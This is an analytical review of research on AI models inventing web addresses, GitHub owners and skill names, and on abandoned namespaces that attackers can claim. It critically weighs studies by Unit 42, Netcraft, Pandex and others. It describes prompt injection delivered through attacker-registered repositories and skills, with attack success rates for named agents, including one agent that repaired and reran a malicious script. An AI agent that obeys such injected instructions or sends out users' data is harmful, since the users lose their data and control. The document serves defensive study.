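The largest study of phantom domains is Unit 42's *Phantom Squatting*, published on 30 June 2026. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells domain and web filtering.

The researchers chose 913 brands in fields such as finance, health care, government and gambling. Their software collected background on each brand's products and wrote realistic questions about the brand's websites and services. The questions were designed to exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as a tendency to accept a false premise, so the models probably made more mistakes than they would in ordinary use.

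Unit 42 gave 685,339 prompts to two small, inexpensive models from different companies, which it does not name, and collected 2.1 million distinct addresses. The table shows the results for each model. The 6.5% and the second model's total are calculated from the other published figures.

| | Model released April 2025 | Model released June 2025 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct addresses | 1.2 million | 0.9 million | 2.1 million |
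| Reported as non-existent | 44.6% | 27.5% | 37.3% (809,455) |
| Whole-domain inventions, as a share of the non-existent | about 6.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% |
| Flagged as malicious | 0.64% | 0.56% | 0.61% (13,229) |

The April model produced many more non-existent addresses than the June model, but the June model gave attackers more domains to register. If the breakdown is right, the whole domain was invented in 5.5% of all the June model's addresses, compared with about 2.9% of the April model's.

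Unit 42 also ran the models at three temperatures. About 34.6% of addresses didn't exist at 0.1, 32.5% at 0.7 and 43.1% at 1.5. Lowering the temperature below ordinary settings therefore didn't reduce the share of invented addresses, much as with invented package names.

The researchers prioritized names that a model produced at every temperature or that both models produced, but they did not publish how many names were in either group.

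### Figures that don't fit together

Unit 42 reports that about 250,000 of the invented domains were available to register. It also reports that 10.8% of the 809,455 non-existent addresses, or about 87,000, had an invented domain. Since 87,000 addresses can't contain 250,000 different domains, at least one of these statements must be wrong.

The researchers define a subdomain error as an invented subdomain under an existing domain, and a path error as an invented path on a registered domain. By those definitions, neither error creates a domain that a stranger could register.

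The researchers describe the non-existent addresses as ones that failed a domain lookup, but path errors make up 49.7% of them. A wrong path can't cause that failure, because the lookup doesn't use the path.

The researchers may have sorted addresses by their form without checking which part was missing, which would explain both problems. An address with an unregistered domain and a long path would then count as a path error. The published examples fit this explanation, since several combine an invented subdomain with a domain that nobody had registered at the time. If so, the 250,000 figure could be correct, but the definitions would be wrong.

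If the definitions are correct instead, the headline share of addresses that fail a lookup falls from 37% to about 19% when path errors are left out, and to 4% when only whole-domain inventions are counted. Until Unit 42 publishes its data or a correction, 250,000 is best treated as the upper end of a wide range.

Somebody had already put something harmful at the 13,229 malicious addresses, because security systems can't flag an address before that happens. About two-thirds of them led to malware and 16% to phishing pages, which imitate a trusted site to steal passwords or money. The models may have reproduced many of these addresses from their training data, although Unit 42 calls them hallucinated. *Scam2Prompt*, which blames contaminated training data, found malicious addresses in an average of 4.24% of the programs written by the four models it tested.

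Unit 42 rules out the possibility that the models recalled the malicious domains from training data, arguing that both models came out before anyone registered the domains. But it gives registration dates for only a few domains, and someone registered one of these, a fake bank domain, on 1 April 2025, two months before the second model's release. That model's training data may well have ended before the registration, but its release date doesn't prove that.

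### Six domains that attackers used

After the tests, Unit 42 watched for registrations of the unclaimed names. It describes six cases, including one in which the attacker had registered the domain long before the tests.

| Business imitated | When someone registered the domain | What the site did |
|---|---|---|
| A postal service's online marketplace | 23 days after the models produced it | Collected payment and identity details |
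| A national postal service | 51 days after | Offered a malicious Android app |
| A sports betting company | 45 days after | Collected passwords from users in Bangladesh |
| A competing betting company | 40 days after | Used the same template, with the same owner |
| A regional European bank | 35 days after | Not described |
| A large bank in the United Arab Emirates | 11 months before | Collected the logins of company administrators |

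The European bank's domain had been registered before and had lapsed, so the models may have seen it in their training data. The study's summary gives 18 days as the shortest warning time, but the shortest in the cases is 23 days. The technical details list a seventh domain without a date, which might explain the difference.

The marketplace case has the most evidence. On 8 March 2026 the two models produced 13 addresses on the domain, some of them at the lowest temperature. On 31 March someone registered the domain and used a phishing kit called Montana Empire to put up a copy of the marketplace. The kit's files included a project folder from an AI coding assistant. Logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy the real shop's pages, write the server software and build a control channel on Telegram.

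Unit 42 concludes that the attacker came up with the domain the same way Unit 42's own system did, from a language model's prediction. The log evidence it reports, however, doesn't show how the attacker chose the domain. The attacker did use a model to write code but may have thought of the name without one.

People could easily have guessed most of these names. Several consist of a brand followed by a word such as "login", "app" or "business", a formula that phishers used long before chatbots existed. The attacker who targeted the bank in the United Arab Emirates, for example, chose the name 11 months before the tests. Unit 42 counts this case as support for its theory, but it also writes that models and "human adversaries independently converged" on the name, which would mean that the attacker did not get it from a model.

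A comparison group, like the one in Churilov's study of package names, would help separate the two explanations. Unit 42 does not report how many of the watched names were registered, or how quickly people register equally obvious names that no model produced. Five later registrations among 250,000 names is one in 50,000. With 913 well-known brands on the list, a few matches would be unsurprising even if no attacker had ever asked a model for a name.

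Other companies also say they can predict phishing domains. EfficientIP said in September 2026 that it had flagged domains imitating the shopping site AliExpress before anyone registered them (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Identify AliExpress Phishing Domains Before Registration*). A watchlist of likely names may therefore help defenders, no matter who thought of the names first.

Unit 42 also identifies no one in these cases who followed a link from a chatbot or an agent. Phishers usually send people to their sites through emails, text messages and advertisements. Unit 42 warns that agents are the most serious target, which is reasonable because they can follow links unsupervised, but the study did not test any agents.

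The claim has nonetheless spread as if the attack were established. The OECD's *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, an entry in its monitor of AI incidents, classes the study as an incident in which harm has already happened. The monitor labels this text as AI-generated. The phishing sites were real, but the evidence doesn't show that invented addresses brought anyone to them.

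Palo Alto Networks has a commercial interest in the subject. In *How AI Hallucinations Create New Security Risks for Users*, Singh advertises the company's "Phantom Squatting Detectors", which are part of its web filter. The registrations are real, but the company's interest is a reason to want the missing counts.

### Asking a chatbot where to log in

Netcraft, which sells a service for taking down phishing sites, ran a smaller test with more ordinary questions in 2025. It asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family for the login pages of 50 brands, phrasing its questions like a user who had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 131 hostnames (domains including any subdomain) on 97 domains. Of these domains, 64 belonged to the right brand, 28 were unregistered, parked or without content, and five belonged to unrelated businesses.

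A parked domain already has an owner, who may be waiting to sell it, so a stranger could have registered only some of the 28. Netcraft also counted each domain once, however many answers contained it, so its figures don't show how often the model answered correctly, although it describes the result as a correct answer two-thirds of the time. If a model gave a bank's real domain in 20 answers and an invented one in a single answer, half of the domains would be wrong but only one answer in 21 would be. The share of wrong answers could therefore be far below 34%.

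The test results were worse for credit unions and regional banks than for global brands. Netcraft attributes this to the smaller institutions appearing less often in training data, which would also fit the pattern for obscure packages.

Code written by models gives a more direct count of domains that a stranger could register. For *Investigating Security Implications of Automatically Generated Code on the Software Supply Chain*, researchers at the University of Delaware extracted web addresses from code by four older models and checked with a registrar whether the unreachable domains were available. The average rate of available domains ranged from 1.67% to 3.35%, depending on the model. One small Llama model had a rate of 0.32% on plain programming questions, but 4.58% when the prompt explicitly asked it to recommend a package.

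These rates mix invented domains with lapsed ones. For example, one available domain had belonged to a JavaScript package that still had 433 downloads a week. Different models rarely produced the same wrong domain, with an average overlap of 0.70%, although overlap is probably more likely for domains built around a famous brand.

### Assistants that search the web

A chatbot with live search can copy an address from a real result, which should prevent most invented addresses. But ChatGPT used web search for only 34.5% of queries in February 2026, down from 46% in late 2024, according to the marketing company Semrush, cited in MediaPost's *Search Fills Gaps For AI Chat Queries*. Tests of chatbots without search therefore still apply to a large part of ordinary use.

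AI systems that search the web still cite some invented addresses. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested about 23,000 addresses that ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had cited as sources. If an address didn't work, they looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy.

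By this definition, between 3.0% and 13.3% of the addresses were invented, depending on the system. The highest rate came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep research mode, in which a model runs many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's deep research system had a rate of 3.5%, so deep research doesn't always lead to a higher rate. Rao and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have combined parts of addresses from several pages, but they couldn't examine the inner workings of either system.

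Some pages that once existed never entered the archive, and the test would count those as invented. More importantly, it counts a made-up article on a real newspaper's website the same as an address on an unregistered domain. If most of the errors are in the path rather than the domain, these percentages greatly overstate what an attacker could register.

Ahrefs' *New Study* (2025) gives an idea of how common path errors are in everyday use. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, checked its own crawler's records for addresses that four assistants had cited. Of the addresses ChatGPT cited, 2.38% returned a 404 error, compared with 0.84% of those in Google's top 20 results. The rates for Perplexity and Gemini were close to Google's, at 0.87% and 0.86%. Some of the missing pages had probably existed once, since old links in ordinary search results fail too.

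A 404 error comes from a working server, so unregistered domains can't appear in these rates. Ahrefs also had records for only about 62% of ChatGPT's addresses, and expects the rest to include many invented ones. The study is good evidence that ChatGPT's links fail more often than Google's, but it can't show how many of them a stranger could take over.

In the most recent test of login links, Netcraft asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity about the login pages of large banks and shops in June 2026. *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports that about 0.28% of the 20,706 links in their answers, or roughly 58, were malicious. These links appeared in 1.7% of the 2,905 answers, and Perplexity returned the most.

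These links led to sites attackers were already running, which the assistants had apparently found through search. In one Copilot answer, the first link was a fake Wells Fargo login page on a misspelled domain. The rate can't be compared directly with the 34% from 2025, because the earlier test counted every domain the brand didn't own and the later one counted only malicious links. Netcraft gives no separate figure for unregistered domains in the 2026 answers.

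Netcraft expects attackers to concentrate on writing pages that AI search tools will find, rather than on registering domains that models might invent. That seems plausible because an attacker whose page is already in the search results doesn't need a model to invent its address. In an earlier campaign that Netcraft uncovered, attackers promoted a fake programming service for the cryptocurrency Solana through tutorials, forum posts and dozens of code repositories. At least five developers copied the malicious code into their own public projects, and some of those projects showed signs of being built with AI coding tools.

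## Agents that fetch invented repositories and skills

A person who gets a wrong link from a chatbot has to open it and may notice that something is off, whereas an agent often follows the link automatically as the next step of its task. *StateMirror* (2026) examined about 4,400 recorded runs of a coding agent and confirmed 9,595 hallucinated tool calls, roughly 8% of the agent's actions. Most of the runs ended in failure, so the rate in ordinary use may be lower.

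Each of these calls either failed when it ran or was blocked by the software around the agent, so the agent had a chance to correct itself. An agent loses that chance if it invents a public name that a stranger has already registered, as with invented packages.

### How a guess becomes an instruction

People usually remember a project's name but not the GitHub account that owns it, which may be a developer's nickname. If a user asks a coding assistant to clone a project (download a full copy) and gives only its name, the assistant has to look up the owner or guess a plausible account name. If nobody has registered the guessed account, anyone can register it and publish a repository there under the project's name.

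The agent then reads what it has downloaded. Repositories usually include a README with setup instructions, and some also contain rules for coding assistants. If a stranger wrote those files, they may contain a prompt injection, which an agent with command-line access can carry out. The text alone can therefore do harm, whereas an invented package is harmful only if its code runs. A skill makes such an attack even more direct because it consists of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow.

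Attackers who rely on prompt injection normally have trouble reaching many agents. Hostile text sent by email reaches only agents that read email. Popular web pages are hard to break into, and few agents visit obscure ones. An attacker who owns an invented address for a popular project would receive some of the requests meant for that project without breaking into anything.

Spira, Cohen and colleagues call this technique HalluSquatting in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (July 2026). They studied GitHub repositories, skills and nine applications that fetch them.

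### Old and new repositories

The researchers first tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic without a search tool. They asked each model 100 times for the command to clone each of 15 repositories. Ten were projects from 2025 that GitHub listed as trending, and five dated from 2013 to 2018.

The models gave the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never gave the right owner.

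Spira and colleagues attribute the gap to training data. Models were right only about repositories that existed before their training data ended. A model can't have learned the owner of a project that appeared later, but the command needs an owner, so the model writes a plausible one. Newer models will have seen the projects of 2025, but other projects will be trending by then, so retraining alone won't solve the problem.

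The old projects were also far more famous, with roughly 200,000 to 340,000 stars (users' bookmarks), compared with 8,000 to 51,000 for the recent ones. An obscure project from 2015 might do much worse than 0.9%, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of age.

A stranger can register only some of the wrong owner names. Of the 6,000 answers about recent projects, 1,602 (27%) named an account that didn't exist. Many others named a real but unrelated account, and only its holder could add the missing repository. Some contained a placeholder instead of an owner's name. The 27% therefore measures the risk better than the 92%, although it ranged from 2.8% to 58% across projects.

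An attacker also needs the same invented name to come up repeatedly. In 26 of the 60 combinations, a single answer made up more than half of the responses. The researchers conclude that one registration would intercept most downloads in those cases. That goes too far, because several of the most repeated answers named accounts that already had owners, and a few were correct.

Different models sometimes invented the same repository address. Of 1,616 distinct addresses, 18 were open to registration and came from at least two models. The researchers estimate that the most common wrong answer for each project made up 9% to 35% of all wrong answers about it.

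### What a search changes

Coding assistants can search the web before they clone a repository, and this made a large difference. The researchers tested Cursor CLI, the command-line version of Cursor, with three models, five fairly recent projects and up to nine phrasings of the request. The table covers the 1,381 runs that produced a usable address.

| | Correct owner | Wrong owner |
|---|---|---|
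| Searched first | 877 (93.4%) | 62 (6.6%) |
| Did not search | 4 (0.9%) | 438 (99.1%) |

The models chose when to search, so the runs with and without a search may differ in other ways. But the same pattern appeared in a separate test of a single model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the ten recent projects. It searched in only 31% of runs, and it was right in all of those and wrong in the rest.

Small changes in wording could determine whether a model searched. Gemini 3 Flash searched in 99% of runs when told to clone a project but in only 2% when asked to print the command for cloning it, and its error rate rose from 12% to 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, searched more often when asked to print the command. Users can't reasonably be expected to know which wording is safe with which model.

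The application matters too. Google's Gemini CLI searched in about 15% of 500 runs on the recent projects, and it never produced a correct address without searching. In 26% of the runs, it gave an address that a stranger could have registered. In another 43%, it produced no usable command, which is harmless.

Searching didn't always help. For one project that shared its name with something else, all three models in Cursor CLI still chose the wrong repository about half the time, even with a wording that worked well for most other projects.

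Product updates can change these results quickly. In January 2026, Cursor CLI with Gemini 3 Flash gave an invented owner for one project in 65% to 75% of runs. By April, a newer version of Cursor CLI with the same model was wrong in 5.6% of runs when told to clone the project, but it was still wrong in 90% when asked to print the command.

### Why skill names go wrong

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, manage files and send messages. It installs skills from ClawHub, a marketplace that had more than 56,000 of them at the time of the study. Each skill has a title for people and a separate identifier for software. When a user asks for a skill by title, the agent has to work out the identifier.

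The agents either dropped a word from the name or turned the skill's title into an identifier when the real one was quite different. In ten attempts at each of 14 skills, OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an unregistered identifier 127 times out of 140. For one skill with more than 200,000 installations, four models produced the same unregistered identifier in 38 of 40 attempts and never found the right one.

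ZeroClaw and NanoClaw, two related assistants that can use ClawHub, also made these errors. With three of the skills and the same model, the three assistants together chose an unregistered identifier in 85 of 90 attempts.

The researchers picked skills whose names were likely to cause such mistakes, so these rates don't apply to the marketplace as a whole. A random sample would probably give a much lower rate, but nobody seems to have tested one.

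The user had supplied the skill's name, so training cutoffs don't explain these errors. Spira and colleagues traced part of the problem to a guide that ClawHub provides for agents to read before installing anything. One word recurs throughout the guide, and the models seemed to treat it as filler when it appeared in a skill's name.

To test this, the researchers gave six chat models the guide and asked which command an assistant should run to install a particular skill. The models dropped the word in 48 of 60 answers, and in 17 of 60 after the researchers reworded the guide. Claude Opus 4.6 made the mistake every time with both versions, so the guide can't be the only cause. In a smaller test without any guide, the models avoided this mistake, but most invented other places to get the skill.

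For three skills documented in Chinese, ClawHub's marketplace search did not include the correct skill in its top ten results when the request was in English.

### From the wrong download to an attack

The researchers then tested whether fetching the wrong repository or skill could lead to a complete attack. For the six coding assistants, they used one popular project and registered the invented address that models most often gave for it. For the three personal assistants, they used a skill. In some tests they tried to make the agent run a hostile program, and in others they tried to make it misuse its own tools, for example by sending the user's conversation to an outside server.

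The table combines these tests, so a range covers different models, versions or types of attack.

| Application | Fetched the researchers' copy | Complete attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 7 of 20 | 20–25% |
| Cursor CLI | 17 of 20 | 30% |
| Gemini CLI | 10 of 20 | 20–35% |
| Windsurf | 20 of 20 | 65% |
| Copilot Chat | 7 of 20 | 35% |
| Cline | 11 of 20 | 45% |
| OpenClaw | 8 to 10 of 10 | 40–100% |
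| ZeroClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| NanoClaw | 10 of 10 | 100% |

Cursor CLI fetched the wrong repository in 17 of 20 trials, but the attack worked in only six of them. Gemini CLI and Cline sometimes read the downloaded files unprompted and acted on them, so a single request could be enough. Cursor, Windsurf and Copilot Chat needed an innocent follow-up question, such as how to run the project, which gave the user another chance to intervene.

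The more freedom an agent has to act, the fewer chances a person has to notice that it has downloaded the wrong project. By default, Cline ran certain types of command without asking for approval. In one trial, an agent fixed a bug in the researchers' malicious script and reran it until it worked. A person might have stopped when they saw the error.

None of the coding assistants refused to run anything because of the hostile files' contents, even when the instructions were blatant. Among the personal assistants, only OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex sometimes refused. It inspected the skill's scripts before running them, so the hostile program succeeded in only 4 of 10 trials, whereas the Claude models ran it every time.

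### How far the attack results can be trusted

The percentages are rough because each test had only 10 or 20 trials. Four successes in 20 trials are compatible with a true rate of about 8% to 42%, and 13 successes in 20 with a true rate of about 43% to 82%. The differences between most of the coding assistants could easily be due to chance.

The choice of project probably made the success rates for coding assistants higher than they would be for a typical trending project. Across models, the registered address made up 51% to 57% of answers about the chosen project, whereas no single wrong answer was nearly as common for the ten trending projects.

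For the personal assistants, the researchers measured the two halves of the attack separately and multiplied the rates. OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, for example, fetched the wrong skill in 8 of 10 trials, and a hostile version of the skill worked in 10 of 10 separate trials, which gives an overall success rate of 80%. This is a reasonable estimate, but the researchers didn't observe eight complete attacks.

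The researchers published only harmless copies of the original skills on ClawHub and, with good reason, added the hostile content only on their own machine. The paper is less consistent about the GitHub test. Its results section describes hostile text in the registered repository, but its ethics section says the researchers changed only their downloaded copies.

As a result, the study did not test whether GitHub's or ClawHub's malware checks would have caught the attack. Those checks might catch some of a real attacker's skills, but they can miss others. Unit 42 found two malicious skills that an account had published on ClawHub on 17 May 2026, and ClawHub had labelled one of them "Pass".

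A successful attack also doesn't always give the attacker control of the user's whole computer. NanoClaw runs its agents in isolated environments called containers, and its developers told the researchers that the attack had stayed inside one. The attacker could still take any data the agent could reach from there.

### What the headline percentages measure

The paper's abstract gives a rate of "up to 85%" for repositories, while the main text reports an average of 92% and a maximum of 100%. These figures come from different tests.

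| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 92% | Average share of answers with the wrong owner, for ten recent projects and six models without search |
| Up to 100%, repositories | Share of wrong answers for one project and one model |
| Up to 85%, repositories | Undefined in the paper |
| Up to 100%, skills | Share of attempts that led to an unregistered identifier, for one skill and one model |
| 20–65% | Complete attacks on coding assistants |
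| 40–100% | Complete attacks on personal assistants |

The 85% figure could refer to Cursor CLI, which fetched the researchers' repository in 17 of 20 trials, or to GPT-5.2, which gave the wrong owner in 85.7% of its answers about recent projects. Neither was the highest result of its kind, so "up to" would be wrong either way.

These percentages don't measure how many people an attacker could reach. That depends partly on how often users ask for a project by name alone, since an agent doesn't have to guess the address if the user pastes it in full. The researchers did not measure this. Their results therefore don't establish the scale suggested by the paper's title, which refers to botnets (networks of hijacked computers), or by Kovacs (2026), who calls the technique "a scalable infection vector" in *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism*.

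The researchers do not report how many strangers downloaded the harmless copies on GitHub and ClawHub, which could have given some evidence of scale. The closest field evidence is for `react-codeshift`, the invented package in copied skills. After its first day online, it drew only a few downloads a day.

### Developments since July 2026

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have independently replicated the study or published the same tests on the newer models that have replaced those in it. There is no known case of an attacker reaching a victim through an invented repository owner or skill name.

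Several vendors told the researchers that the problem fell outside their bug-bounty rules, but ClawHub said it was considering changes. OpenClaw now records the selected publisher, version, security-scan status and source for each ClawHub installation. Its *HTTP API* documentation shows skill names that include the owner and describes redirects from a skill's old name to its new one. These features should make it easier to see which skill an agent has chosen, but they don't guarantee that it chose the right one.

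Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in the command-line version of Claude Code on 14 August 2026, so that it asks for approval less often. Claude Code was not among the nine applications in the study, so its error rate in these tests is unknown. But users who see fewer approval requests have fewer chances to notice an unfamiliar account name.

Searching can also lead an agent to a hostile repository, as a real campaign shows. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) describes about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories, more than 800 of which posed as skills or MCP servers (programs that connect agents to outside services). Island, which sells a secure browser to businesses, asked three assistants to find such tools without giving them any links.

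Gemini and ChatGPT each recommended a malicious repository as the best place to start. Claude Code recommended a legitimate one, but in one run it also offered a malicious alternative and repeated its installation instructions. In other runs, it recognised the danger and refused. Island doesn't say how many runs it made, so we can't calculate an error rate from these examples.

The attackers had copied or made up projects and published them under convincing accounts. The assistants found these projects through search, so the attacks didn't depend on a model inventing a name. The assistants in these examples also only passed on links or instructions, and a person would still have had to run the download.

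## Abandoned names in documentation, code and model hubs

An agent can also get a dangerous name from a genuine source. The installation instructions on companies' own websites sometimes include names that nobody owns. In August 2026, researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported that coding agents inside large companies had installed packages under such names.

### Instructions written for agents

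Pandex studied llms.txt, a text file that describes a website to language models. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. According to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), the file should contain a title, a one-paragraph summary and an annotated list of important pages. Software companies often add setup instructions so an agent can install a product without reading all its documentation. Some sites also publish a longer version called llms-full.txt.

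Many site owners may never have read their own file. Common Crawl found 584,107 of these files in its July 2026 crawl, and plugins (add-ons for website software) had produced two-thirds of them. One plugin with about three million installations creates the file by default, according to webhosting.today's *the file nobody watches* (2026).

三村 (2026) reports in *AIエージェント向け「llms.txt」にサプライチェーンリスク 未登録パッケージを正規文書が指示、Fortune 500環境でコード実行を確認* that Alon Hertz of Pandex started with about 15,000 companies and found files on 6,214 live domains. The domains belonged to defence contractors, large technology companies and members of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies by revenue. 三村 reports 8,565 files, but Schneier (2026) reports 8,265 in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, so one figure is probably a misprint.

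Of these files, 120 pointed to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Each was on a different site, so about 1.9% of the sites were affected. The researchers counted 237 such references in all. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* reports that the references included packages from six registries, expired domains, and abandoned subdomains on hosting platforms such as Vercel and Netlify. Anyone could claim one of those subdomains by opening an account with the platform.

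Only some of these names were abandoned in the strict sense. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists the possible causes as renamed packages, abandoned packages, copying mistakes and documentation made up by a language model. In the last case, the model would have invented the name before the company published it. There seems to be no breakdown of the 237 references by cause.

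### Who installed the packages

The researchers registered a handful of the unclaimed names and published harmless packages that contacted their server when a computer ran them. The first message arrived within four minutes, from what Hertz identified as a Fortune 500 company's network. A message from another Fortune 500 company arrived within the hour, and a few dozen more came over time, some from startups. The researchers didn't break into any system, and they withheld the companies' names while the companies fixed the problem.

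To show what had started each installation, the package recorded the chain of programs that led to it. The chain normally leads back to a terminal window if a person typed the install command, but it also contains the agent's program if an agent issued the command. According to Schneier, the recorded chains included Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

This is much better evidence than a download count. A mirror that copies a package never runs it, so the package sends no message. Some security scanners run new packages in an isolated environment, but they would not need a coding agent to start them.

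However, the published accounts don't report how many of the few dozen messages came from agents. The chain shows which program ran the command, but not where that program found the name. An agent could have taken it from the company's ordinary documentation or from a file in the user's project.

A separate test makes llms.txt a plausible source. Hertz tested two command-line agents, using five model set-ups in all. In some cases the task mentioned only a vendor's name, and the agent found the vendor's documentation itself and installed an unregistered package that the documentation recommended. 三村 gives no success rate for this test, so the test shows that agents can make this mistake but not how often.

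Most llms.txt files probably reach no agents. Ahrefs found that 28% of the 137,000 domains it checked, all users of its analytics service, had an llms.txt file. In May 2026, 97% of those files received no requests, so a wrong name in a typical file would have been harmless that month. Software companies' files may well get more requests, since coding agents have a reason to look for setup instructions.

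webhosting.today criticises the llms.txt specification for having no provision for signatures or integrity checks. Those would help against somebody who tampers with the file, but they wouldn't help here. The company really did publish the instruction, so a signature would confirm that the file was genuine while the name in it still belonged to a stranger.

### The name that somebody else had taken

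During the study, the researchers found that a stranger had already registered one name that agents could get from the documentation of Clerk, a company that provides login services for websites and apps.

The mistake came from confusing a command with a package. Clerk publishes a real package, `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, which includes a command with a different name. If a user has installed the package, npx finds the command on the user's computer. Otherwise, npx looks on npm for a package with the same name as the command, and downloads and runs whatever it finds. The stranger had published a package under that name. Clerk has since changed its instructions to also specify the real package.

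The evidence that this was an attack on agents is weak. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), a 24 July entry in a public database of malicious and vulnerable software, describes a package with no working features that sent the user's name, the computer's name and the current folder to an outside server. The entry classifies the package as a probe for typing mistakes or dependency confusion, and doesn't mention agents or llms.txt. The package's version numbers, 7.7.7 and 8.8.8, would fit an attempt at dependency confusion.

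Whoever published the package may have been hoping to collect bug bounties or preparing a more harmful attack. Agents could have installed it by following Clerk's instructions, but there is no evidence that any did, and no victim is publicly known.

### Model names on Hugging Face

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name followed by the model's name, much as GitHub identifies a repository. Programs use this identifier to download the model. In September 2025, Unit 42 reported that anyone could register the name of a deleted account and upload a different model under the old identifier, a technique it called model namespace reuse.

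If an owner deletes an account that still holds a model, programs that load the model stop working, and somebody may investigate. If the owner first transfers the model to another account, the deletion is harder to notice because the programs keep working. Hugging Face, like GitHub, redirects requests to the new location until a stranger claims the old combination of account and model name.

Unit 42 tested this on two cloud services, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both let customers choose a Hugging Face model from a catalogue and run it on the provider's computers. Both catalogues still listed models whose owners had deleted their accounts.

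The researchers registered abandoned account names and uploaded models containing code that would connect back to them. They deployed the models through the two services, and the code gave them access to the environments where the models ran. In Google's case this was a container with limited permissions, so the researchers had not taken over the wider service. Google told them it had started scanning daily for models with missing owners.

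The researchers also found thousands of public code repositories that referred to reusable model names, though many of the programs may no longer be in use. In the cloud tests, they deployed the models themselves, so there was no outside victim.

These tests involved AI because a stranger could replace a model. No agent chose or fetched the model. An agent setting up a project from an old tutorial could follow the same reference, but Unit 42 did not test that.

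A replacement model could also do harm without containing hostile code. An attacker could upload a working copy of the original with a backdoor trained into it, and a scanner that looks for suspicious code in model files would not detect the backdoor.

### Released account names on GitHub

GitHub's rules for renamed and deleted accounts leave source code open to the same kind of attack. In 2023 the security company Aqua took 125 million repository names from GitHub activity logs for June 2019 and checked a 1% sample. It found that a stranger could have taken over 36,983 of the 1.25 million names, or 2.95%. If the sample was representative, the full list contained about 3.7 million such names.

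Most of those repositories probably had few users, so the total is a poor measure of how many people were in danger. But Aqua also found examples in the code of well-known companies. The download instructions for one Google project pointed to the old account of a startup that Google had bought. GitHub still redirected users to the right code, but the redirect would stop working if somebody claimed the startup's old account name.

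Packages for the Go programming language are particularly exposed to this problem because many take their names from GitHub addresses. The security company VulnCheck reported in 2023 that strangers could take over more than 15,000 repositories behind Go packages. Over 9,000 of these were vulnerable because their owners had changed usernames, and over 6,000 because their owners had deleted their accounts.

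Go's naming system keeps outsiders from registering most invented names, but it gives little protection once an owner abandons an account. Go's public download service keeps copies of versions it has already delivered, so the main danger is a new version published by the account's new owner.

In May 2022, an attacker took over phpass, a PHP package for protecting stored passwords. The maintainer had deleted the GitHub account that hosted it, and the attacker re-registered the account name and published an altered version. AI played no part in this case or in the Aqua and VulnCheck counts. An AI agent that follows an old link would be exposed in the same way as a person or a build system (software that automatically assembles a program from its parts).

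### npm's trusted repositories

A flaw in npm's Trusted Publishing feature became public in October 2026. It also came from identifying a repository by its name. Trusted Publishing lets a developer choose a GitHub repository as the source of new versions of a package. npm then accepts releases from that repository without a stored password that an attacker might steal.

npm identified a repository by its name, not by the permanent identification number that GitHub gives it. A repository that takes over an old name has a different number, so npm could have told the two apart by checking it. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports that the security company Bloom found more than 1,500 packages exposed to attack by this flaw. GitHub, which owns npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported it.

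The packages had more than 10 million downloads between them, but Adebayo doesn't report that anyone had exploited the flaw.

Bloom blocked a customer's agent from installing one of the packages. The package was vulnerable to a takeover but had not necessarily been taken over, so the software may have been safe. A person installing the same package would have faced the same risk.

The argument for treating agents separately is that they install many packages. Bloom found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine, not counting the dependencies installed with them.

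Bloom sells protection against this kind of risk, and Adebayo doesn't say how many of the packages were new to the projects. Many of the installations were probably repeats, since agents rarely add new dependencies to existing projects. Repeat installations can still be dangerous when a familiar package changes publisher, because a project that automatically accepts the newest version could install a stranger's code.

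### Abandoned storage addresses

Amazon's storage service S3 keeps files in "buckets", and each file's web address includes the name of its bucket. When the security company watchTowr studied these names, anyone could claim the name of a deleted bucket. Programs that still used the old address would then request files from the new owner's bucket.

watchTowr registered about 150 abandoned buckets that software or documentation still referred to, at a cost of a little over $400. In February 2025 it reported that the buckets had received more than eight million requests in about two months. The requests came from government and military networks, banks and large companies, among others. Many were for software updates, ready-to-run programs, and images of whole virtual machines.

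The number of systems at risk may be much smaller than the number of requests, because one machine can request the same missing file thousands of times. Some programs also check an update's signature before running it, which would have stopped a replacement file. But the logs show that many systems were still following the old references, and watchTowr could have sent them files of its choice.

Some versions of `bignum`, an npm package for calculations with large numbers, downloaded part of the program from an S3 bucket during installation. The security company Checkmarx reported in 2023 that an attacker had claimed the bucket's name after its owner deleted it, then served an altered file that stole users' login details. The package on npm had not changed, so comparing it with an earlier copy would not have revealed the attack.

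Neither watchTowr nor Checkmarx attributed any of the downloads to AI agents. Agents could follow such addresses, and Pandex's abandoned hosting subdomains are a close equivalent, but the reports of agents running Pandex's code involved packages. There seems to be no published test of what agents do with an abandoned storage address.

### Lapsed links in skills and tool listings

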